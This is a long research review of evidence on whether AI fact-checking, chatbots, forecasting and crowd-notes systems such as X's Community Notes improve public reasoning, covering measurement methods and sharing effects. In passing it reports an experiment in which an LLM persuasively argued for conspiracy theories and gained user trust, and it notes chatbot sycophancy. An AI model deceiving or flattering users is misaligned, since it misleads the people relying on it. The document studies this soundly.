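# Do AI tools improve public reasoning? The evidence from fact-checking notes, chatbots, forecasting and deliberation

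## What better public reasoning means and how it is measured

Public reasoning is how the members of a society work out what is true and what to do about it. People take part in it when they read the news, check a rumour, vote or argue with a neighbour. Social media platforms, AI companies and academic researchers have built tools to help, which some advocates call epistemic tools. Many now use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tools come in four kinds: fact-checking notes, chatbots, forecasting tools and deliberation tools.

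Crowd notes are short corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts. On X, contributors to Community Notes write notes and rate one another's. A note appears under a post only once it reaches "helpful" status, which a bridging algorithm assigns when people who usually disagree with each other rate the note helpful. Meta runs a similar system.

An AI fact-check is an LLM's verdict on a claim, usually with an explanation. Many people ask a chatbot instead of consulting a formal fact-check. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) estimates that 13% of eligible UK voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election.

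AI forecasting systems state the probability of a future event, such as inflation above 3% next month, sometimes by averaging many separate forecasts. In AI-mediated deliberation, an LLM collects the opinions of a group and drafts a statement that its members might all accept. (Deliberation here means structured discussion in which people weigh reasons before they form a group view.)

Whether any of this improves public reasoning depends on what counts as improvement, and researchers have counted very different things.

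### What the studies record

| Outcome | What researchers record | Does it measure truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief accuracy | How closely a person's beliefs match the facts | Yes |
| Discernment | Average belief in true claims minus average belief in false ones | Yes |
| Unaided performance | How well people judge new claims once the tool is gone | Yes |
| Calibration | How well stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right | Partly: someone who is right half the time, and says so, is perfectly calibrated |
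| Sharing | What people post, or say they would post | Only if researchers compare true posts with false ones |
| Trust | How reliable people feel a tool or a source to be | No |
| Endorsement of a group statement | How many members accept the wording | No |

Trust causes the most confusion, because people can mistake a trusted tool for a good one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, the behaviour of taking a system's advice. Neither shows whether people take the advice only when it is right. In an experiment with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a conspiracy theory with an LLM that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy reported greater trust in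 AI than those who heard the case against it, so anyone who measured only trust would have judged the deceptive chatbot to be the better tool.

What people share can also differ from what they believe. In the same experiments, the LLM shifted average belief substantially in both directions, but only the debunking conversations had much effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. Asking people whether a headline is accurate can also change what they are then willing to share, so DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, asked separate groups about belief and sharing.

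Endorsement measures agreement. A group can unanimously accept a false statement, and on a question of values there may be no fact to check the statement against. A "helpful" rating on a crowd note is also a form of endorsement, though the note's accuracy may influence it.

Calibration matters most in forecasting, where accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *ForecastBench*). People can also be badly calibrated about their own skill. MIT News describes an experiment in which 67 people judged news items over four weeks with help from a chatbot. Roughly a quarter of them felt they were getting better at it while their performance without the chatbot declined.

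### Discernment, and why false claims are not enough

Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that showing that people believe fewer false claims after using a tool is not enough to establish that it protects them from falsehoods. They may simply believe fewer claims of any sort.

In a hypothetical experiment, people rate their belief in claims from 0 to 100. They average 60 for true claims and 40 for false ones, so their discernment, the difference between the two, is 20. Tool A lowers both averages by ten points, which makes people more sceptical but leaves discernment at 20. Tool B raises belief in true claims to 65 and lowers belief in false ones to 30, so discernment rises to 35. An experimenter who tested only false claims would rate the tools equally, because both lower belief in those claims by ten points.

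Tool A looks even worse when we account for how often people encounter true and false claims. Guay and colleagues point out that true news is far more common than false news. Suppose that nine claims in ten are true, and measure belief accuracy as the average distance between a person's belief and the right answer (100 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). That distance starts at 40 points. Tool B cuts it to 34.5, while Tool A raises it to 48. A tool can therefore leave discernment unchanged and still make people's beliefs less accurate overall. The simple subtraction counts a one-point rise in belief in true claims the same as a one-point fall in belief in false ones. Researchers who would weigh the two differently should say so before they run the experiment. They should also report the results for true and false claims separately.

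*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* uses signal detection theory, a standard account of how people tell a signal from noise, to distinguish truth sensitivity (the ability to tell true claims from false ones) from the acceptance threshold (how readily a person accepts claims in general). In these terms, Tool A shifted the threshold, while Tool B improved sensitivity.

The difference score has a technical weakness, however, which has led to a dispute. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) modelled people whose ability to tell true claims from false ones stayed the same while their use of a seven-point rating scale varied. The gap between their mean ratings of true and false claims was about 1.0 points when they spread their answers along the scale and 2.2 when they mostly chose 1 or 7. An intervention that only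 made people's ratings more extreme would therefore appear to improve their discernment. Higham and colleagues recommend using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) instead, which amounts to the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. The AUC hardly changed across their model cases.

The choice between the two measures can decide whether an experiment counts as a success. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) briefed US adults on the persuasion strategies that recur in false claims, reminded them that persuasive language does not make a claim false, and had them rate 20 claims. Compared with no briefing, the true-false gap widened by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant, while the AUC rose from 76% to 80%,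 which was barely significant. Belief in true claims stayed the same, so the briefing had not simply made people suspicious. The gap did widen, by 0.42 points, on claims that participants called unfamiliar. But Guo and colleagues had registered the overall gap as their outcome in advance, so the overall result was null by their own standard. Both results would fit a real effect too small for a sample of 749 to pin down.

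### How much a tool's accuracy is worth to its users

An accurate tool helps people only through what they do with its answers. If *a* is the share of questions that the tool gets right, the accuracy of the people who use it is

*a* × P(user right | tool right) + (1 − *a*) × P(user right | tool wrong)

where P(user right | tool wrong) is the probability that a user reaches the right answer when the tool has given the wrong one. Suppose that users are right 85% of the time when the tool is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. A tool with 90% accuracy then brings them to 0.80, and a tool with 60% accuracy brings them to only 0.65. These users lean towards deference, meaning that they adopt the tool's answer whether or not it is right, and so they gain only as much as its accuracy allows. At the extreme of pure deference the two probabilities are 1 and 0, and the user is exactly as accurate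 as the tool.

The formula also shows who benefits from using a tool. With the same two probabilities, someone who is right 60% of the time alone does better with any tool that is right more than half the time. Someone who is right 75% of the time alone does better only if the tool is right more than 80% of the time, and does worse if it is right less often than that.

Real data fit this pattern well. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave people difficult claims with explanations from GPT-3.5, a now outdated model whose verdicts were right 78% of the time. Readers judged 87% of claims correctly when the explanation was right and 35% when it was wrong. From those figures, the formula gives an overall accuracy of about 76%, close to the observed 74%. Other participants read Wikipedia passages instead and judged 73% of claims correctly,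 including 79% of those GPT-3.5 had got right and 54% of those it had got wrong. This group had no AI verdict to defer to, so worse AI explanations would have lowered accuracy only among the people who relied on them.

People can also reject good advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode its correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and its wrong advice in 9.7%. Even if every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, they would have been right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice. Changes to the interface altered how often people followed the adviser but did not make them better at telling its good advice from its bad.

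What the tool displays can still matter. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), found that raters over-relied on an AI fact-checking assistant when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when it displayed only search results and evidence. As the raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping and the versions with verdicts began to do harm, much as the arithmetic would lead us to expect when people's own accuracy is catching up with the tool's.

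### Four levels of evidence

Claims that a tool improves public reasoning can rest on any of four findings, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. The tool is accurate.
2. People are more accurate while they use it.
3. They stay more accurate afterwards, on new claims and without the tool.
4. The public as a whole is better informed.

None of these guarantees the next. A tool's accuracy, like a person's, has to be measured on true claims as well as false ones. DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified 90% of false headlines but did not improve the discernment of the people who saw its verdicts. The model labelled only 3 of the 20 true headlines as true, called 4 of them false and gave no definite verdict on the other 13. It was therefore correct on only 21 of the 40 headlines, which left its users with little to gain.

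People who perform better with an AI tool may not perform better without it. In the four-week experiment that MIT News describes, the 67 participants were 21% more accurate when the chatbot assisted them, but by the fourth week their unassisted accuracy on new items had fallen 15 percentage points from where it began. The sample is small, but the results show why a study of assisted use cannot replace a study of what people learn.

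Estimating a tool's effect on the public from its effect on individual users requires knowing how many people use it, who they are and what else changes. If Tool B reached 13% of a population and did not affect anyone else, average discernment would rise by about 2 points instead of 15. Effects on other outcomes may offset even that gain. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) cautions that an intervention may work against only some types of misinformation or change only some outcomes.

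### Compared with what?

How much an AI tool helps depends on what it is compared with. In trials with 2,858 people in the UK, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured belief in true and false political claims before and after participants researched a topic with either a chatbot or a search engine. Knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount in both groups, so chatbots made people better informed than doing no research would have, but no more accurate than a web search did. The benefit to the public therefore depends on what chatbot users would otherwise have done, and some of them would surely not have looked anything up. AI can also save time. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people needed about one minute per claim with the AI explanation and two and a half with the Wikipedia passages.

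Human fact-checking is a harder standard for AI tools to meet than no help at all. In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, fact-checks by people raised belief discernment by 18 percentage points, while those from ChatGPT 3.5 produced no gain. But human fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of claims online, so for a claim that nobody would otherwise have checked, the realistic comparison is with no help.

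Some researchers use the AI alone as the baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were more promising on tasks where people outperform the AI. Jain and colleagues used this advantage. Their AI checked sentences with 87.7% accuracy, against 75.1% for the average rater, but people did better on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. Giving people those sentences, along with the evidence, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

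The two baselines can give opposite impressions of the same result. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, a large improvement over people alone but almost none over the AI, which scored 37.7%. The gain was significant only where the AI's suggestions were correct. For someone whose job is to check AI output, the right baseline is the AI's own score, because the job requires only the right label. For citizens, the fairer baseline is whatever they would have read or believed without the tool, because a correct verdict informs no one if it changes nobody's mind.

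## Three views of what the tools do

Researchers and commentators disagree about what happens when a tool gives a correct verdict to someone who believes otherwise. Some expect the person to learn something true. Others expect people to follow whichever source they trust, so their beliefs will be only as accurate as that source. A third group worries more about how years of getting ready-made answers will affect people's own reasoning than about any single answer.

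### The accuracy view: people lack good evidence

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it meets, and concluded that facts would rarely change believers' minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand questioned this, suggesting that earlier corrections may have failed because the evidence was thin or didn't address the believer's own reasons. One person who doubts the moon landings may point to the flag that seems to wave, another to the lack of stars in the photographs. A friend who can explain the flag may have no answer about the stars. Rand told MIT Sloan that "it's hard to marshal just the right set of facts". An LLM can draw on a large amount of information and fit its reply to the reason a person gave.

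Rand suggests in Masters of Scale's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* that believers had not found the evidence themselves because people may have little motivation to search for evidence against their own beliefs. He adds that they would not necessarily ignore it if they came across it. If so, the obstacle is that believers don't come across the evidence, and AI can easily supply it.

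If evidence is what persuades people, true claims should also have an advantage. The reasoning, set out in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), is that true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, so they should be easier for an LLM to argue for. If that advantage held even when the LLM was allowed to lie, it would be a hopeful sign for public debate.

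Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to everything people read. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describe five possible tools:

- **Community notes for everything** would attach context to misleading material anywhere on the internet.
- **Rhetoric highlighting** would flag loaded language and citations that do not support the claim.
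- **Reliability tracking** would collect a public figure's past statements, check the facts, predictions and promises in them, and give a separate rating for each type.
- **Epistemic virtue evals** would test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation.
- **Provenance tracing** would let a reader follow a claim back to the original data.

Some of these are already affordable. Forethought estimated that an AI-written note would cost roughly one to ten cents per post at December 2025 prices, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Constant rhetoric highlighting would cost far more. With five LLM calls per sentence, an hour's reading could use 3 million tokens (the fragments of text that LLMs process) and cost at least a dollar, perhaps hundreds.

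Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from a change in what people are willing to say in public. Suppose a politician gains 10 points of support from a lie and loses 50 if voters find out. On average, the lie helps the politician only while the chance of exposure is below 20%, so a tool that raised that chance from 10% to 30% would make honesty the better choice. But where everyone lies, exposure does little damage. If the politician would lose only 12 points, the lie helps until the chance of exposure passes 83%. Forethought therefore describes two stable conditions, or equilibria. In a high-honesty society, people investigate suspected lies and punish them, so most public information is reliable. In a low-honesty society, lying is unremarkable and often benefits the liar. New technology can disrupt either equilibrium, and Forethought hopes that good tools, if they arrive in time,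 will move society towards honesty.

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews expects the LLM chatbots that people already use to give them more similar pictures of reality, as network television once did in the United States. A social media feed shows each person different material, whereas an LLM behaves in much the same way for everyone until a user gives it some context. Matthews quotes the philosopher Dan Williams: "Whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it." Matthews's main doubt is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, which can lead a few people into delusions that no one else shares.

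All of this works only if people believe the checker. Forethought admits that people with poor ratings would have a reason to discredit the tool and could even build rivals to it.

### The trust view: people follow sources

People can rarely check an expert's answer for themselves. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and others. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccine safety is usually in the same position. They can see whether the answer sounds confident, whether it comes with an explanation and whether they like the source, but none of these guarantees that the answer is true. Marchal and colleagues warn that the mere presence of an explanation can create misplaced confidence.

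If such cues are the main thing that persuades people, people will mostly defer to the tool, and any gain in an experiment will reflect the accuracy of the tool the researchers chose. A well-liked tool will change minds that an equally accurate tool with a bad reputation would not. The supposed advantage of truth also seems less certain, because an argument can be compelling without accurate evidence.

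Some beliefs may be hard to change with information from any source. In Nautilus' *Conspiracy theorists can be deprogrammed*, the psychologist Oktar describes "functional" beliefs, which tie people to a family, religion or political group. Giving one up puts those ties at risk, so Oktar would not expect information alone to have a large and robust effect. Other people believe a subject is unknowable. Someone who thinks the climate is too complex for scientists to study can dismiss any amount of evidence about it. To persuade such people, a correction may need to come from someone their community accepts.

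In *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which works against extremism and disinformation, traces the difficulty with crowd notes to the rule for publishing them. The bridging requirement earns the notes trust, but the two sides often fail to agree on the most divisive falsehoods, even when the evidence is clear.

In a simplified example, a note appears only if at least 60% of raters in each of two equally large political camps approve it. A note exposing a faked photograph of a shark on a flooded road gets 80% approval in both camps and appears. An equally accurate note on a claim that the last election was stolen gets 85% in one camp and 20% in the other, and stays hidden. If the platform required only an overall majority, the election note would appear with 52.5% approval, but most of one camp would see the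 platform endorse something they reject. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that overall confidence in Community Notes could fall if notes appeared more often. Professional fact-checkers, by contrast, concentrate on divisive claims, and critics accuse them of imposing the truth from above.

Community Notes appear under the words "Readers added context they thought people might want to know", and de la Fuente and colleagues attribute some of the trust in the notes to that modest wording. A tool could copy the wording without being any more accurate. But the ISD researchers think notes do more than change trust. They value the evidence and explanation in the notes, and recommend that platforms combine crowds with professional fact-checkers.

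### The erosion view: people stop practising

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how people could each be right to rely on an AI tool and still contribute to a shared loss of knowledge. For example, someone deciding how to invest must learn how shares and bonds work, which is general knowledge, and how much risk they can bear, which is specific to them. They tend to learn both through the same effort, and some of the general knowledge spreads to other people. An AI system that recommends a portfolio removes much of the reason to make that effort. The investor may well get a better portfolio, but the community gains less general knowledge.

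Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the mechanism to one equation:

next year's knowledge = (1 − *δ*) × this year's knowledge + *λ* × effort

Here *δ* is the share of general knowledge that a community loses each period, and *λ* is the amount that each unit of effort adds. Knowledge settles where gains match losses, at *λ* × effort / *δ*. If both parameters are 0.1 and effort is 0.8, knowledge settles at 0.8. If AI advice halves people's effort, it settles at 0.4. It may then fall further, because people with little general knowledge to interpret their own situation benefit less from learning about it, so they make even less effort.

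In the full model, general knowledge can eventually vanish if the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. Past a certain point, more accurate advice can therefore leave society worse off in the long run, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making it less accurate to preserve the incentive to learn. By contrast, tools that help people pool what they know always raise welfare in the model. By that reasoning, crowd notes should be fairly safe, at least while people write them.

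Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has estimated how much people reduce their effort as AI improves, which is the crucial quantity. Curiosity and professional standards may keep people working. People may also turn to harder problems and add to public knowledge there, in which case the mechanism would fail.

Other writers are more worried about lost skill. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, attributes the threat to a "principle of least effort". He expects LLMs to improve reasoning only if users put learning ahead of results. Marchal and colleagues add that AI that anticipates people's questions could weaken their curiosity as well as their judgement. As AI produces more information than people can verify, they may also come to need AI to check it.

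Dependence on a few suppliers is a further danger. If most people consult systems trained on similar data for similar purposes, Marchal and colleagues fear a "monoculture" in which everyone frames problems and weighs evidence in the same way. Matthews welcomes this convergence, but concedes that network television converged on a limited and slanted consensus. Whether convergence helps depends on how good the shared view is and how easily people can correct it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to compare AI systems that each pool knowledge about one place or topic with a single global system. In the model, replacing the specialised systems with the global one makes learning worse on at least one matter.

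The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the most pessimistic case. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another, and they call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Better accuracy would not answer their objection. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed how AI can undermine human expertise whether or not it is accurate. A reliable tool could do so by giving people less reason to train or consult experts.

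Marchal and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and Google Research, think the outcome is still open. They write about "epistemic AI agents", systems that pursue knowledge without continuous human direction and shape what people know. Such agents could protect people from deception and help a patient question a doctor's advice, but the authors expect good results only if the agents meet demanding conditions. The agents must be competent, which includes telling established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. They must give their evidence, and state what would prove them wrong, in enough detail for others to challenge their conclusions. They must also be honest about the limits of their knowledge and revise their conclusions when the evidence changes.

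Even an agent that met those standards could make its users lazy. Marchal and colleagues therefore want agents to support people's reasoning instead of replacing it. For example, an agent given a student's notes might ask what the student thinks of the notes' structure before offering to write the essay. Society would need reliable records of where information came from, better teaching of critical inquiry, and continued support for librarians, journalists and academics. Libraries and universities could maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected, human-checked collections that can serve as a reference for the truth.

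The authors see obstacles to their plan. Users may prefer an assistant that spares them the work, and companies that depend on keeping users have a reason to supply one. A record of who produced a claim does not make the claim true. The loss of skill may take years to show, and by then the technology will have changed.

### What each view predicts

Few of these writers make predictions as specific as those below, but their mechanisms imply them.

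| View | Discernment when the tool is right | Discernment when the tool is wrong | Unaided performance | Coverage of contested claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rises, most where the evidence answers a person's own doubts | Falls only a little, because false claims have weaker support | Holds steady or improves, as people remember the evidence | Grows as checking gets cheaper |
| Trust | Rises among people who trust the tool | Falls among the same people, by about as much | Barely changes | Stays thin wherever publication requires consensus |
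| Erosion | Rises at first | Falls, and by more as people lose the skill to notice errors | Declines with long use | May be wide, but with a narrowing range of perspectives |

All three views predict a gain when the tool is always right, so an experiment with such a tool cannot distinguish between them. The useful evidence comes from cases where the tool makes mistakes, where people have to manage without it, or where a platform must decide whether to publish an unpopular correction.

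Each view could also be true of a different tool. A chatbot might answer a person's particular doubts about a vaccine, while the consensus rule of a notes system prevents it from correcting a rumour about the same vaccine. Two views can also fit the same tool over different periods. For example, in the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, good advice leads people to neglect their own learning.

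## Do crowdsourced notes correct beliefs or only slow sharing?

Researchers can count the reposts, likes and deletions that follow a note on X, but they cannot see what its readers come to believe. Most of the evidence on crowd notes is therefore about sharing, and the little evidence on belief comes from survey experiments. On X, reposts of a misleading post fall by about half or more once a note appears under it. But in a recent experiment, notes changed what people believed and did not clearly change their willingness to repost false claims.

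### How the algorithm chooses a note

The previous section imagined two political camps and a 60% bar in each. X's real rule has no fixed camps, and X does not need to know anyone's politics. Contributors, who must rate other people's notes before they may write their own, mark each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". These count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The ratings fill a small part of a very large table, with a row for each rater and a column for each note. The algorithm then finds the numbers that come closest to reproducing those ratings with this formula:

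predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- **μ** is the overall average rating.
- **iᵤ** is the rater's leniency, meaning how generously they rate notes in general.
- **iₙ** is the note's quality, meaning how well people rate it after allowing for everything else in the formula.
- **fᵤ** and **fₙ** place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. When both have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. When the signs differ, it lowers it.

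The algorithm calculates viewpoint scores from the ratings alone, placing people closer together the more often they agree about notes. The fitting procedure penalises large values, and does so more heavily for iₙ than for the viewpoint scores. As a result, when a note's ratings could reflect either its quality or its appeal to one side, the algorithm favours the second explanation.

X displays a note when iₙ reaches a threshold, which was 0.40 in July 2024, when Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues collected the data for *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (2026). X has since experimented with the scoring. According to a submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), in November 2025 X announced a trial of a new way to combine ratings, after critics complained that notes were slow to appear.

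To see what the formula does, suppose that 100 people rate two notes, the average rating is 0.5, and all raters are equally lenient (so iᵤ is 0). Ninety of the raters have a viewpoint score of +1 and ten have a score of −1.

| Note | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Average from all 100 | fₙ | iₙ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.05 | No |
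| Cross-party | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.025 | 0.425 | Yes |

For the one-sided note, 0.5 + iₙ + fₙ must equal 1.00 and 0.5 + iₙ − fₙ must equal 0.10, so iₙ is 0.05. (The example leaves out the penalty on large values.) The two notes have nearly the same simple average, and a rule that displayed every note at least 0.40 above the overall average would have displayed both. Another 900 enthusiastic raters from the larger group would not bring the one-sided note any closer to the threshold.

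The formula does not measure truth, so accuracy matters only if raters on both sides reward it. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar bridging rule. *Trust the crowd* (Vu and Saling, 2026) cites several studies in which crowds and professional fact-checkers largely agreed, which offers some reassurance about the quality of crowd judgements.

A note can also lose its helpful status. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note correcting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, which reached that status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its Telegram channel, with more than 160,000 subscribers, to vote the note down, and within about a day the note was gone. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and one other. Even without a campaign, ratings tend to polarise once a note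 is public, as people who share its author's viewpoint approve it and others vote against it. Most displayed notes seem to keep their status, but notes on divisive subjects, which had the most trouble getting displayed in the first place, are the most exposed to this polarisation.

### What happens to sharing

Posts get fewer reposts over time whether or not anyone corrects them, so simply comparing reposts before and after a note appears would overstate the note's effect. A difference-in-differences design adjusts for this by comparing the decline with that of similar posts over the same hours. Suppose that posts with notes fall from 100 reposts an hour to 30, while similar posts without visible notes fall from 100 to 75. If the posts with notes would also have fallen to 75 without them, the notes reduced reposts by 60%, from 75 an hour to 30.

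Chuai and colleagues applied this method to X. They began with 237,180 English-language posts, published between October 2022 and June 2024, for which contributors had written notes; X had displayed a note on 36,082 of them. The researchers paired posts with displayed notes and posts with hidden notes, using features such as the author's follower count and the post's topic and sentiment. They assigned each hidden-note post its partner's display time and compared reposts in the two groups before and after that time. The final comparison covered 40,900 posts.

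Over the next 12 hours, notes reduced reposts by 61.2%. The effect grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth. X's published recommendation code does not demote posts with notes, so the researchers attribute the fall to users' own choices.

Another method, synthetic control, compares each noted post with its own weighted mixture of posts without notes. The weights are chosen so that the mixture closely tracks the noted post until the note appears, and the gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Researchers who used this method on X found that notes cut later reposts by 46% and likes by 44%. These effects are smaller than the 61.2%, but still large.

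Neither method can rule out that something else reduced sharing at the time a note appeared. If a newspaper debunks a rumour at noon, raters may approve a note about it at one o'clock, just as readers of the article stop sharing the rumour. Both methods would attribute the whole drop to the note. In Chuai and colleagues' data, however, the two groups hardly diverged in the hours before the notes appeared, so outside events are unlikely to explain much of so large an effect.

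Notes reduced reposts by 62.5% among left-leaning users and 62.6% among right-leaning ones. If conservatives trusted notes less than liberals did, this result contradicts the trust view, which predicts that a correction will work mainly on people who trust its source. Whether users had interacted with the post's author mattered more than their politics. The reduction was 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the author and 58.6% among people who had. Notes also had less effect on posts from verified users and accounts with many followers, and on posts about politics or health. So they were weakest when a politician or celebrity addressed a loyal audience, though the effect was still substantial.

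An earlier comparison of engagement on X before and after the launch of notes, which Vu and Saling cite, found no reduction. Notes may have been less effective then. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues' *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), a preliminary version of the same analysis, found that notes reduced reposts by only 24.5% in the first month after the public launch and by 70.5% after 21 months. The earlier comparison was also a harder test for notes, because it measured all engagement, including sharing before a note appeared.

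### Most notes arrive late

In the 2026 analysis, half of the helpful notes appeared more than 18.1 hours after the post was published, and the average delay was 62.9 hours. Posts that eventually got a note received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours, so the typical note appeared after most of those reposts.

If 70% of a post's reposts come before the note, and the note cuts the rest by 60%, total reposts fall by 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%. Chuai and colleagues got a similar result from their data, using a model to predict how many reposts each noted post would have received without its note. They estimated that notes reduced a post's reposts over 36 hours by an average of 14.9%, with a median of 10.1%. Total reposts across all the posts fell by more, about 19%, from a predicted average of 2,222 per post to 1,792. Notes must therefore have reduced reposts by a larger percentage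 on the posts that would have spread furthest.

The estimates that notes cut sharing by 61% and by 15% can both be right, because the first counts only reposts made after the note appears and the second counts all reposts. The same distinction applies to professional fact-checks. Chuai and colleagues mention internal Meta data suggesting that labels on false election posts reduced total sharing by about 8%. Meta has also claimed that later sharing of fact-checked posts fell by about 80%, but it was making those posts less visible as well as labelling them.

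The researchers estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post. With a 24-hour delay, they could not detect any effect on the total.

### Why authors delete their posts

X's data do not show when an author deleted a post, so Chuai and colleagues could not compare deletions before and after a note appeared. Instead, they compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below 0.40, the threshold for display. A note that scores 0.41 is hardly better than one that scores 0.38, but X displays only the first. If deletions jump at the threshold, the display of the note is the likely cause. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, does not depend on finding a good match for each post.

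The odds that an author would delete a post were 94.3% higher when X displayed the note. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the deletion rate rose by a smaller percentage. In the 2024 version, authors deleted 9.8% of posts whose notes stayed hidden, and a 94.3% rise in the odds would bring that rate to about 17.4%. The number of posts that became inaccessible through account suspensions or privacy settings did not jump similarly, so X itself does not seem to have been acting on the notes.

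A team from the universities of Rochester, Illinois and Virginia found a smaller effect. People were 32% more likely to delete their post when its note was public than when it was not, according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*. Starting from the same 9.8%, that would bring the deletion rate to about 13%. The two figures come from different comparisons, but both suggest that public exposure makes deletion more likely.

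In Rochester Beacon's *Is 'crowd-checking' a cure for misinformation?* (2026), Rui, one of the researchers, attributes the deletions mainly to authors' concern for their reputation and the social pressure they feel. That would fit Forethought's hope that exposure will discourage dishonesty. But it means that a deletion is weak evidence that the author changed their mind, because people can remove an embarrassing post and still believe it. Deleting a post also removes its note, so people who saw the post earlier will find no correction if they come back.

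### How many misleading posts get a note

These effects apply only to posts that have notes. If one misleading post in ten gets a note, and the note cuts that post's reposts by 18%, reposts of misleading posts as a whole fall by only 1.8%. But posts with notes tend to get more reposts. In the 2024 version, their median was 432 reposts, against 258 for posts whose notes stayed hidden. If the same ratio held between misleading posts with notes and those without, the overall fall would be about 2.8%.

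Researchers cannot use X's own data to check the assumption that one in ten misleading posts displays a note. The often-quoted figure of about 10% is the share of *notes* that X displays. Of the posts that someone had written a note for, 15% displayed one. Neither figure includes misleading posts that no contributor wrote about. To count those, researchers need a list of false posts from another source, and the result depends heavily on which list they use.

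In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, looked for false claims on X about the US midterm elections. It found that 93.1% had no note and that only 13 posts had one, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes the 93.1% as a share of sampled posts. The arithmetic supports this, since 13 noted posts would imply a sample of about 188, while NewsGuard's separate election tracker listed only 27 false claims. It is less clear how NewsGuard picked the posts. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) says that the news agency AFP, which reported the figure, did not explain the calculation. If the sample included many posts from small accounts,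 which few contributors would see, coverage would look worse than it was for the posts that most people saw.

In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, an article for the digital deception newsletter Indicator, Mantzarlis (2026) looked instead at posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes had appeared on 20.5% of those on X and only 3.0% of those on Instagram. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. The posts on AFP's list are probably more prominent than most, because professionals thought them worth checking. They also had more time to acquire notes than the midterm posts, and note writers could link to AFP's published fact-checks. That could explain why X did better on this list than on NewsGuard's.

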